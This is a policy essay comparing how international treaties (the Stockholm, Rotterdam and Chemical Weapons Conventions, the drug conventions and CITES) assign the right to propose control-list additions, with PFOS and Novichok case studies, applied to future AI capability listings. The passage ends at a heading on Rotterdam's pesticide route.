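# Who may propose additions to international treaty control lists, and who should be able to propose AI capabilities

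## How items are added to treaty control lists, and where the right to propose fits in

Many international treaties have to control a growing set of things. They usually do this with a control list, which is an annex, schedule or table naming the items the treaty controls. The Stockholm Convention lists persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that resist breakdown and travel across borders. The Rotterdam Convention lists hazardous chemicals and pesticides that a government may refuse to import. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients for declaration and inspection. The UN drug conventions of 1961, 1971 and 1988 respectively cover narcotic drugs, psychotropic substances such as amphetamines, and the precursors used to make illicit drugs. CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, lists species.

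Each of these treaties specifies who may start a listing, which is the addition of an item to a control list. The right of initiative is the legal power to file a proposal that the treaty's bodies must then process. It usually belongs to the parties, meaning the states and regional organisations, such as the EU, that the treaty binds. Governments are now discussing international controls on AI. If those controls ever use a list, someone will need the same power to propose additions to it.

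### Why the list is easier to change than the treaty

*Article XV Amendments* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a hard route and an easy one for making changes. The hard route applies to amending the convention itself. At least a third of all parties must first say, within 30 days, that they support considering the proposal. A special conference must then adopt the amendment by a majority of all parties with no vote against, and every party that voted in favour must ratify it. A single party can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or delay it indefinitely by voting for it and then not ratifying it.

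Changes to the chemical lists skip that process. If the Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments, recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change passes. If a party objects, the full Conference decides at its next session. Governments don't have to ratify the change in either case. The convention says it allows this easier route to ensure its "viability" and "effectiveness". If each new compound required a fresh round of ratifications, the list would soon be out of date.

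The same thinking appears in proposals for AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online, calls its own numerical thresholds guesses and says that such details plausibly belong outside the treaty text.

An easy route, though, works only for items of the kind the treaty already covers. The 1961 drug convention dealt with substances that act like cannabis, cocaine and opium, and when amphetamine-type stimulants spread, governments judged that they needed a new treaty, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) guide *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). An easy route can also bind governments to a listing without their signature. Several treaties let parties opt out. A party to the Stockholm Convention can declare that it does not accept a particular listing, and a party to CITES can enter a reservation.

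### The stages of a listing

Somebody first has to notice a danger, and this usually happens outside the treaty, in a hospital, a police laboratory or a factory. Treaties do little to organise it. *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020) calls for parties to encourage research and monitoring on candidate pollutants, within their capabilities. The Rotterdam Convention is stricter, because a party that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home must notify the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, within 90 days of the measure taking effect (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014).

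The proposer then files the proposal with evidence. A drug notification should give the chemical formula and supporting material such as statistics or clinical data, and a Stockholm proposal must contain the information specified in one of the convention's annexes. The secretariat checks only that the required information is there, before any decision about whether the chemical should be controlled. For Rotterdam notifications, it has up to six months to complete this check.

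That question belongs to evaluation, the technical assessment of a proposal after someone has filed it. A review committee, which is a standing group of experts, often does this work by screening proposals and advising the parties. The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* outlines the three steps its review committee follows. The committee first screens the proposal against set criteria. It then writes a risk profile to judge whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. Finally, it weighs possible control measures and their social and economic effects. Governments designate the experts on Rotterdam's committee, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' regional environment body.

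"Evaluation" means different things in different treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, has 60 days to assess how a proposed change would affect the convention and its implementation. This study of the consequences of listing is much narrower than the Stockholm committee's inquiry into the chemical itself.

Next, all or some of the parties decide whether to add the item. Under the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions, the decision belongs to a Conference of the Parties, where every party has a seat. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides on drug listings. The 1961 convention requires a simple majority of those voting, while the 1971 and 1988 conventions require at least 36 votes in favour. A government without a seat on the Commission has no vote, but any party may ask the UN's Economic and Social Council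 to review the decision.

Finally, the change takes effect, after a delay that varies widely between treaties. A listing under the 1961 drug convention binds each party on the day it receives notification. Under the 1971, 1988 and chemical weapons conventions the normal delay is 180 days from notification, and under the Stockholm Convention it is a year. Of these treaties, the 1961 convention also has the most direct remedy for urgent dangers, because the Commission may order parties to apply the convention's standard controls provisionally while the evaluation is still under way.

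### Four powers that people confuse

A body that takes part in a listing may have the power to inform, to propose, to evaluate or block, or to decide. News reports and policy papers often don't distinguish between these powers, so a claim that an organisation "can add" an item may refer to any of them.

Informing is the weakest power and the most widely shared. Observers at the Stockholm Convention, for example, may send data to its committee once a proposal has passed screening. A scientist or company with no formal role can go a little further and petition an authorised body to consider making a proposal, but that body may refuse. Unlike a petition, a proposal must be processed by the treaty's bodies. Once a party to the Stockholm Convention files a complete proposal, the secretariat must forward it and the committee must examine it, even if everyone else opposes it.

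The power to evaluate proposals can matter more than the right to make them when the evaluator is a gatekeeper, meaning that a proposal cannot reach or pass a vote without its favourable finding. The World Health Organization (WHO) is a gatekeeper under the 1961 drug convention, because the Commission may accept or reject WHO's recommendations but cannot add a substance that WHO has not recommended. Under the 1971 convention, WHO's findings settle the medical and scientific questions, but the Commission may still go against its recommendation on economic, social, legal or administrative grounds. The Stockholm committee is also a gatekeeper, but the parties can overrule it. If it sets a proposal aside, a party that persists can eventually take the matter to the Conference.

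The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty people most often get wrong. Only a party may propose a change. The Director-General evaluates proposals and may add information, but this evaluation cannot block a proposal. The Executive Council makes the recommendation, and even a recommendation to reject goes to the full Conference if one party objects.

Some treaties do not clearly separate these powers. Most notifications to the Rotterdam secretariat, on their face, only report domestic law. No single party proposes a listing on this main route. Instead, the review begins once valid notifications about the same chemical have arrived from two of the convention's regions. CITES goes furthest in the other direction for Appendix III, one of its three lists. A party may add a species that it already protects at home without a vote, so it proposes and decides the listing in a single act.

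The table gives the rules for adding an item. For CITES it covers Appendices I and II, the lists that need a collective decision.

| Treaty | Who may propose | Who evaluates | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm Convention | Any party | Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | Conference of the Parties |
| Rotterdam Convention, main route | No party alone: notifications of national bans or severe restrictions from two regions start the review | Chemical Review Committee | Conference of the Parties |
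| Rotterdam Convention, severely hazardous pesticide formulations | A developing country, or one with an economy in transition, that has problems with the product on its territory | Chemical Review Committee | Conference of the Parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | Director-General; the Executive Council then examines and recommends | All parties, by not objecting for 90 days; otherwise the Conference |
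| 1961 drug convention | Any party, or WHO | WHO, as gatekeeper | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| 1971 drug convention | Any party, or WHO | WHO | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| 1988 drug convention | Any party, or the International Narcotics Control Board | International Narcotics Control Board | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| CITES, Appendices I and II | Any party | Secretariat, which consults parties and other bodies and makes recommendations | Conference of the Parties |

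Governments may propose additions in every row of the table. Only the drug conventions also let outside bodies do so, namely WHO and the International Narcotics Control Board, a treaty body that monitors the drug trade. No secretariat or company has this right.

### What a capability listing would be

No treaty in force has a capability listing, meaning an entry that names something an AI system can do, such as breaking into defended networks unaided, as grounds for control.

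A treaty could list things that are simpler to define than capabilities. It could name particular models, which would make it easy to tell what the entry covers, but the entry would be out of date as soon as the developer released a successor under another name. It could also control any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors could in principle use hardware records to establish how much computing a system's training used before anyone had tested the system. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and the limit would miss a system that reached the same ability with less.

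A capability listing covers a dangerous ability itself, so it would apply to any system that has the ability, including one its developer has never released. But capabilities are hard to measure. Competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains a listed drug, but teams testing the same model may disagree about what it can do, because the result depends on the tools they give it, the time they allow and how hard they try. Under the Stockholm Convention, the screening criteria describe properties, such as persistence, and the annexes then name the chemicals that have them. A capability listing would put the property on the list, and someone would have to establish, model by model, which systems have it. Evaluation would therefore matter more than it does for chemicals, and would continue after the listing.

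Imane Bello, a commentator on AI policy, points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (2026) that a US executive order of 29 September 2026 gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence". Bello argues that if the term applies to every system, it can no longer identify the more capable systems that call for closer checks. An entry on a control list would need a much narrower description, tied to a test.

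The closest official language is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders and ministers had signed when it appeared on 21 September. The signatories ask UN member states to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement does not specify who would set the thresholds or who would have standing to say that a system had crossed one.

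### Where AI diplomacy stood in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

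The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also pointed to two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which each country has a voice. Such a framework could operate with or without a control list. His call sets a deadline for governments but does not bind them.

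Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, France had hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and leaves the text open to others. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. In September, President Trump had brought technology executives together to sign their own agreement, mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

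Of the four powers, the Paris Call mainly deals with informing. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories together promise to work on rapid alerts and a common framework for evaluation. The declaration sets no shared risk limits and gives nobody a right to propose any. The lack of limits is one reason the French safety group CeSIA called the declaration weak. The signatories recognise only the value of exploring whether a wider cooperation mechanism would help.

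So the right of initiative over AI capabilities is still unassigned. There are five main positions on who should have it:

- Governments alone should propose, each acting by itself if it wishes, because they will have to carry out the controls and answer for them.
- Several governments should have to act before a review begins, so that one state's rivalry or mistake cannot set the process going.
- An independent expert body should be able to propose, since it may recognise a danger that governments have missed or would rather not raise.
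- The secretariat should have the power, as the permanent staff who would see reports from every party.
- AI developers and other private bodies should be able to propose, because they may be the first to learn what a system can do.

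## The case for letting only governments propose: the Stockholm and Chemical Weapons Conventions

One reason to let only governments propose listings is that only they can pass the laws a listing requires. When the parties to the Stockholm Convention add a chemical to Annex A, the list of chemicals to be eliminated, governments have to ban its production and use at home and restrict its import and export. A government that proposes a chemical is therefore proposing a duty for itself, and it does so in its own name, in front of the other governments that would share that duty.

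Some of those governments would also have to pay, because Article 13 of the Stockholm Convention obliges developed countries to provide "new and additional financial resources" so that developing countries can meet the agreed extra costs of complying. Each new chemical can increase those costs. It seems fair that the governments who pay them should control what comes up for decision, but this only partly supports the current rule, because the countries that receive the money have the same right to propose.

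Governments can also screen out weak candidates before filing. Article 3 of the Stockholm Convention requires parties that assess pesticides and industrial chemicals under their own laws to take the convention's screening criteria into account. A government may therefore have studied a chemical for years, and restricted it, before proposing it to the other parties. The European Commission made a similar argument when it wanted the EU and its member states to file only jointly. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) gave the aim as ensuring that proposals "are justified and have sufficient support".

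Each party can propose an addition on its own. A government may keep quiet about a danger, particularly one that its own industry or army created, but it can keep that danger off the list only if every other party is also silent or doesn't know about it. The Stockholm Convention has 186 parties, according to *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (Allan, Calabretta and Dubrova, 2024).

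### From one party's proposal to a decision

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, a party proposes a chemical for listing by sending the secretariat a proposal with the information that Annex D requires. This information must address whether the chemical persists in the environment, builds up in living organisms, can travel long distances, and harms people or the environment. Other parties and the secretariat may help prepare the proposal. A government with few chemists can therefore get a lot of help with the drafting, but it must submit the proposal itself.

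The secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and sends it to the review committee. The parties nominate the committee's 31 experts and the Conference appoints them by region, with eight each from Africa and from Asia and the Pacific, seven from Western Europe and other states, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Central and Eastern Europe. If the committee finds that the chemical meets the Annex D criteria, it invites parties and observers to send the data for a fuller study of the risk. Otherwise it sets the proposal aside.

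Any party may then resubmit the proposal, stating its concerns and why the committee should reconsider. If the committee sets the proposal aside again, the party can challenge that decision. The Conference must consider the challenge at its next session and may order the proposal to proceed.

For proposals that pass screening, the committee drafts the risk profile and collects technical comments on it from parties and observers. A lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this stage. If the committee rejects the proposal then, the process for reviving it is slower. A party can ask the Conference to have the committee gather more information for up to a year and then reconsider. The party can challenge the committee's decision only after a second rejection.

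After studying control measures, the committee makes a recommendation to the Conference, which decides "in a precautionary manner". The parties must first try for consensus. If they fail, a three-quarters majority of those present and voting can adopt the listing. A party then has a year to opt out, and some parties declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they had separately ratified it.

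One party's proposal can succeed despite considerable resistance, as it did with the pesticide endosulfan. The EU submitted its proposal for the committee's third meeting, and the committee deferred it for a year to get more information. At the next meeting, the proposal passed screening only by majority vote, though the committee usually decides by consensus. Allan and colleagues record further majority votes on the risk profile and the control measures. The Conference of the Parties then listed endosulfan at its fifth meeting, with exemptions for some uses.

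By September 2024 the Conference had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended. This is good evidence that the process screens out weak proposals at some point before the final decision. The figure doesn't show how much of that screening governments do before filing, because it excludes proposals that the committee set aside or was still reviewing.

In July 2018, Russia proposed changing these rules by amending Article 8 and Annex D. It withdrew the proposals at the 2019 Conference when the parties could not reach consensus, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

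### Who has used the right

Any of the Stockholm Convention's 186 parties may propose a chemical for listing, but few have. The convention's *Reviewed chemicals* names the proposer for 13 chemicals or groups of chemicals. The EU proposed six, Mexico three, Norway two, and Sweden and Canada one each.

That page is incomplete, but other records fill some of the gaps. EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation, lists the EU as the proposer of short-chain chlorinated paraffins and Norway as the proposer of the flame retardant HBCDD. Chemycal's *7th meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.17)* attributes the proposal for the pesticide chlorpyrifos to the EU and the one for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins to the United Kingdom. Switzerland proposed the plastic stabiliser UV-328 and a group of brominated dioxins and furans. The dioxins and furans were the only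 entry in 2026 on the Stockholm Convention's *Chemicals proposed for listing under the Convention*.

| Proposer | On the convention's own page | From other records | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Mexico | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Norway | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sweden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 | 19 |

A few chemicals are still missing from this count, so the totals are minimums. Even so, the pattern is clear. Every proposer in the table is in Europe or North America, and Mexico is the only developing country. Africa, Asia and the Pacific hold 16 of the 31 seats on the review committee, but no government from those regions appears as a proposer. (Ethiopia used a different power in October 2024, when it sent the Conference a proposal to amend Annex A directly.)

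My best guess would be that the evidence is the main obstacle, but the sources only support this indirectly.

 

At the committee's 2024 meeting, the chair said that exemptions for chlorpyrifos needed a scientific basis. The Kenyan member, John Mumbo, asked how members from countries that lack capacity could be expected to supply one. A proposal to list a new chemical requires at least as much data as an exemption.

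New chemicals are harder still. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2021) reported that the committee found two recent candidates, UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus, particularly challenging because scientists had not studied them extensively. Members doubted whether drifting plastic and seabirds counted as a way for UV-328 to travel long distances. But they let it through screening in January 2021 and agreed a year later that it warranted global action, so one mid-sized government got a poorly studied chemical through review. A new AI capability would probably resemble UV-328 more than an old pesticide like lindane, because little evidence would be published and a developer would hold much of the rest.

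### Sweden, PFOS and the members of a bloc

Sweden's only proposal in the table, to list PFOS, led to a lawsuit. PFOS is a long-lasting chemical that manufacturers used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant coatings. Sweden wanted the EU and its member states to propose it together, but in September 2004 it told the other governments that it might go ahead alone. These facts come from the European Court of Justice's judgment in the case, *Commission v Sweden* (2010).

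In March 2005 the Council, where the member states' governments meet, recommended proposing up to three more chemicals under the Stockholm Convention. It told experts to look first at chemicals the EU already controlled, which did not include PFOS. On 6 July a Council working group agreed that PFOS had the characteristics of a persistent organic pollutant. But the group planned to propose it under a regional treaty, the Aarhus Protocol, and only after the Commission had put forward controls within the EU. The group also heard a warning that a Stockholm proposal might lead developing countries to ask for more financial aid.

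Eight days later Sweden filed its own proposal. The Commission sued, and Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom intervened on Sweden's side.

Sweden and its supporters argued that Sweden had not breached a common EU position on PFOS because none existed. They also said that a proposal binds no one, since only the Conference can list a chemical and the EU could still opt out afterwards. The Netherlands added that nobody could expect Sweden to wait indefinitely when the member states and the Commission agreed that PFOS was a serious risk.

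The Court rejected these arguments in April 2010. It held that a common position doesn't need to take any particular form. The Council's conclusions and the working group's minutes showed a strategy of not proposing PFOS under the Stockholm Convention for the time being, partly for economic reasons. By proposing PFOS on its own, Sweden had "dissociated itself from a concerted common strategy" and broken its duty to cooperate in good faith. This duty applied even though the EU and its members shared the power to act on the matter. The Court dismissed a second complaint, about the procedure for concluding international agreements.

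Much of the Court's reasoning was based on how the convention treats blocs. The EU may cast as many votes as it has member states in the convention, but only if none of them votes separately, so Sweden and the EU could not both vote on the chemical Sweden had proposed. The EU also had too few votes to stop a listing, and the Court doubted that the EU could cleanly opt out of one that its own members had proposed and supported. A member's proposal could therefore leave the EU bound by a rule it had chosen not to seek.

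None of this stopped the proposal. The review committee accepted it at its first meeting, in November 2005, and the Conference listed PFOS in 2009, a year before the judgment. Sweden had asked for a listing in Annex A, but the Conference chose Annex B, which restricts chemicals. Sweden's filing was valid under the convention but breached EU law, so the Court declared the breach and ordered Sweden to pay costs. EU Monitor includes PFOS among the seven chemicals it credits to the EU and its member states.

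The case supports the claim that governments weigh the costs before they propose, but it also shows them agreeing that a chemical is dangerous and then holding back the proposal, in part because of those costs. It weakens the point about 186 separate parties, since every EU member state is one of them and none can safely submit a proposal that goes against an agreed EU strategy. Delgado Casteleiro and Larik argue in *The Duty to Remain Silent* that the Court has turned a duty to make best efforts into a strict duty to refrain from acting. That may slightly overstate this judgment, which depended on the EU having a common strategy. The Court didn't have to decide what a member state may do when there is none.

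The European Commission now seeks a Council decision before the EU files a proposal, as it did for a siloxane, a silicon-based chemical. An AI treaty that the EU joined could raise the same problem, because the EU has its own AI law. A member state that wanted to propose a capability against the EU's common position could expect the Commission to cite the PFOS judgment.

### Article XV, step by step

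The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets only governments make proposals, but its process is shorter and has fixed deadlines. The Director-General must evaluate a party's proposal and may add information to it, but may not submit one.

Under *Article XV Amendments*, the proposing party sends its text and the necessary supporting information to the Director-General, who promptly passes them to all parties and the Executive Council. Other parties may add information. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal and the Council has 90 days to make its recommendation, both counted from the same date.

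The parties then have 90 days to object. An approved change takes effect after a further 180 days, unless the Council recommends a different period or the Conference decides on one.

An unopposed proposal should therefore take about 360 days from filing to entry into force. The Council cannot shelve a proposal, because it must make a recommendation and any party can send the matter to the Conference by objecting.

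### The Novichok listing

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the most dangerous chemicals, did not change for more than two decades after the convention entered into force in April 1997. It did not include Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention, and its Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General, knew of the reports. The Board's chair mentioned a former Soviet scientist's account of the agents in remarks on its findings for the 2013 review of the convention, published as the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013). The Board said that it had "insufficient information to comment" on whether the agents existed or what their properties were. It did not recommend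 changing the schedules, although some observers had called for a change.

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated and had for years failed to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia denied any involvement. The OPCW collected samples at Britain's request, and its designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any of the schedules. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed one person.

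The fullest account of what followed is *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) by Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time. In April 2018 several governments raised the idea of changing the schedules but looked to the secretariat to do it. Guatemala asked the secretariat whether the attack might lead the parties to use Article XV. Italy wanted the secretariat to work with industry and the Board on proposing measures. Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. In Kelle's view, the governments calling for a draft did not fully appreciate that one or more parties had to make a formal request.

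The Director-General could still ask for advice. On 2 May he asked the parties for information on new types of nerve agent, to help the Board prepare a report. Only Russia publicly acknowledged responding. The Board reviewed the scientific papers and patents but found too little to verify any claim about the agents. In its report of 3 July, the Board suggested considering whether changes to the schedules "would be warranted", and urged governments to share what they knew without helping anyone make the chemicals.

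The United States, Canada and the Netherlands filed a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, 105 days after the Board's report. It covered two broad families of chemicals. By one estimate, these included about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some of the variants. The Director-General found no obstacle to listing them. The Executive Council recommended on 14 January 2019 that the parties adopt the proposal (OPCW, *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The Council acted by consensus, and Russia dissociated itself from that consensus but did not block it.

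Russia had filed a rival proposal at the end of November. It had five parts, and its versions of the same two families were much narrower, covering only seven chemicals between them. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019), Russia's representative called the joint proposal politically motivated. He said that one of its two example chemicals was almost three times as heavy as the substance found in Salisbury and might not exist. He complained that the secretariat had ignored additional information from Russia and that the sponsors had not given clear answers about the research behind their examples.

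The Director-General found that one of the five parts of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted the parts as a package, the Council voted in February to reject all five. In April, Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both proposals went to the Conference. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) quotes the British ambassador calling Russia's objection a "cynical attempt" to undermine the OPCW.

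The two sides then negotiated. Russia dropped the part that had failed the evaluation and, in the OPCW's *Note Verbale 1868 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2019), asked the Conference to treat the two proposals as a package. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the Conference adopted both together by consensus on 27 November 2019.

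| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 or 30 November 2018 (accounts differ) |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from filing | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from filing | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection | 90 days from recommendation | Russia, 9 or 10 April 2019 (accounts differ) | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
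| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, in modified form |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The changes took effect 600 days after the first filing, though Kelle gives the date as 20 June 2020, which would make it 613 days. Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, so the dispute added about eight months.

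### Would another proposer have been faster?

If Britain was right about the Soviet programme, Russia probably knew more about these chemicals than anyone, but it had good reason not to propose them, since doing so might have meant admitting that it had failed to declare them. Russia could not block a listing by staying silent, because three other governments were free to propose one, and its later objection only delayed one listing. Its rival proposal also made the list longer, as two of the four new entries in Schedule 1 come from Russia alone.

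However, those governments had been free to file proposals since 1997, and none did until after the poisonings. The right to propose is of little use to a government that lacks the evidence or prefers not to reveal it. The OPCW's discussions repeatedly included concerns that published details might help others make the agents.

This evidence suggests that the main problem before 2018 was a lack of information, which giving the Board the right to propose would not have solved. In 2013 that right would have changed nothing, because the Board did not have enough information even to say that Novichoks existed. In 2018 it might have saved some or all of the 105 days between the Board's report and the joint filing, but even that is doubtful, since the Board still could not verify which structures were Novichoks. The three governments were willing to file without publishing the research behind their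 examples, which a scientific board would have found much harder to do.

### When a general ban covers what the list leaves out

The late listing also mattered less than it might seem, because the convention defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Using a Novichok to poison someone was therefore already illegal in 2018. The Board had stressed in 2013 that the definition would cover any chemical that someone might use as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule.

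The schedules determine which chemicals governments must routinely declare and open to inspection. They also affect what inspectors can detect. In 2013 the Board warned that if the OPCW's reference database held only scheduled chemicals, inspectors might miss others that could serve as weapons. After the 2019 decisions, the OPCW added data on some of the new chemicals to that database.

Kelle argues that no list of chemicals will ever be complete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule itself. Because the general ban still covered the agent, Britain and 44 other parties could use the convention's formal procedure to demand an explanation from Russia, although Kelle reports that the reply did not address their questions.

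An AI treaty would have this protection only if its drafters included it, for instance by banning certain harmful uses of AI whether or not the capability involved was on the list. If the treaty controlled only listed capabilities, a dangerous unlisted one would remain uncontrolled until a government proposed it and the others agreed. Silence from well-informed governments would then do far more harm than it did with Novichoks.

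## Requiring action by more than one government: the Rotterdam Convention

Under its main route, the Rotterdam Convention considers a chemical only after governments in two different regions have banned or severely restricted it. That is a demanding condition for a listing with quite mild legal effects. When the parties add a chemical to Annex III, the convention's control list, each importing country receives information about the risks and decides whether to accept shipments. The secretariat circulates those decisions, and exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect them. Diplomats call this procedure prior informed consent, or PIC. According to the United Nations' draft report of the 2025 Conference, delegates were still reminding each other that a listing is not a ban.

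The procedure mainly helps governments that cannot test every chemical themselves, but many of them don't complete it. According to the Rotterdam Convention's twice-yearly bulletin, the *PIC Circular*, only 58 of the 167 parties had sent in every import decision due on the 55 chemicals whose deadline had passed by mid-2026, and ten had sent none.

The convention spreads information about decisions that regulators have already made, so a listing starts from a national measure rather than a diplomatic proposal. The measure must be a final regulatory action, meaning the government needs no further legal step to put it into effect. Under the treaty text published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, a chemical counts as banned if a government has prohibited all its uses as a pesticide, or all its industrial uses, to protect health or the environment. It also counts as banned if a government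 refuses to approve it for first-time use, or if its manufacturer withdraws it and there is clear evidence that safety was the reason.

### From two national bans to a listing

Under Article 5, a government that takes such an action must notify the secretariat. According to the Rotterdam Convention's account of the process, the secretariat sends notifications to the Chemical Review Committee once it has two about the same chemical from different regions, each containing everything Annex I requires. The convention divides its parties into seven regions for this purpose.

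The committee judges each notification against the criteria in Annex II. The most demanding criterion requires the government to have acted on a risk evaluation that reflects conditions in its own country, such as how farmers there apply the product. Deliberate misuse of a chemical does not by itself justify a listing. The committee cannot recommend a chemical if only one notification passes, as the Rotterdam Convention's *Chemicals not yet recommended for listing* explains. If notifications from two regions pass, it recommends a listing and drafts a guidance document to help importing countries decide. The Conference of the Parties must then agree to the listing by consensus.

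In October 2019 the committee found valid notifications for the herbicide amitrole and for nonylphenols, a group of industrial surfactants, but all the valid notifications for each came from a single region. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–10 October 2019* (2019) records that work on both had to stop until a government in another region acted.

The pesticide terbufos took about two years to go from the committee's recommendation to a listing with legal effect, not counting the time the first notification had waited for a second. The committee recommended listing it at its 17th meeting, in 2021, and adopted the guidance document at the next one, in 2022, as the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported. The Conference listed it in May 2023, and the listing took effect on 22 October that year.

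Another pesticide, iprodione, passed through the committee at the same two meetings. The Conference failed to list it in 2023 and again in 2025. Both chemicals had met the two-region rule and satisfied the committee, so neither requirement explains why the parties listed only one of them.

### The case for waiting for a second region

The best argument for the rule is that a government is unlikely to ban a chemical nationally just to embarrass a rival, because it would have to resist pressure from manufacturers and tell farmers to stop using a product they may depend on. Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, one party can start a review without first restricting the chemical at home.

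Requiring action in a second region helps guard against listing a chemical because of a local problem. A pesticide may be dangerous in one climate or farming system and manageable in another, and a ban in a second region suggests that the problem is more widespread. The requirement also prevents the governments of one region from determining the international list by their own rules alone. Europe, for example, counts as one region no matter how many of its governments restrict a chemical.

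Another advantage of the rule is that no minister has to decide to launch an international case, because parties have a legal duty to report their bans. Sweden and its EU partners argued at length over whether to propose PFOS, even though they all agreed it was dangerous. Under Article 5, that argument should not arise once a ban is in force, but a government can still avoid the duty by not banning the chemical.

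A ban shows that a government was worried enough to act, but not necessarily that anyone had measured the risk in that country. At its September 2025 meeting, the committee reviewed 35 notifications covering 18 pesticides and found that many did not meet the criteria. According to IISD's *CRC 21 advances work on pesticides amid evolving HHPs governance landscape*, the main reason was that many governments had based their bans on other methods that their own laws allowed, rather than on a risk evaluation under local conditions.

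### Countries that cannot produce a valid notification

The rule's main weakness is that it gives the most influence to countries with well-staffed regulators, while the harm often occurs in other countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* reports that the committee has often struggled with notifications from countries that may lack the capacity to run scientific tests or find the information for a convincing file.

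This happened to Mozambique despite its efforts. An FAO project there studied which pesticides farmers used and how they were exposed to them. The findings contributed to bans on several products, and Mozambique notified the secretariat (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). *Highlights and images for 26 September 2025* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025) reports that the committee had to set aside several of Mozambique's notifications. It also notes how hard it is to document exposure and link it to one pesticide in rural areas far from the capital.

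Many notifications never reach the committee. The Rotterdam Convention's undated page *Chemicals awaiting a matching notification of final regulatory action* reports that over 200 notifications that the secretariat has checked for completeness are waiting for a match from a second region. The number of chemicals is probably lower, since several governments in one region may have reported the same one.

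New notifications are arriving slowly. The December 2025 circular contained eight from four parties, according to the BRS Conventions' *The 62nd edition of the Rotterdam Convention PIC Circular is now available*, and the next, half a year later, contained four from two parties. The secretariat asks governments to give priority to chemicals that already have one notification, but at this rate most of the queue will remain for years. Weak regulators are probably only part of the reason, since governments have little cause to ban a chemical that nobody in their region uses.

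### The pesticide route under Article 6

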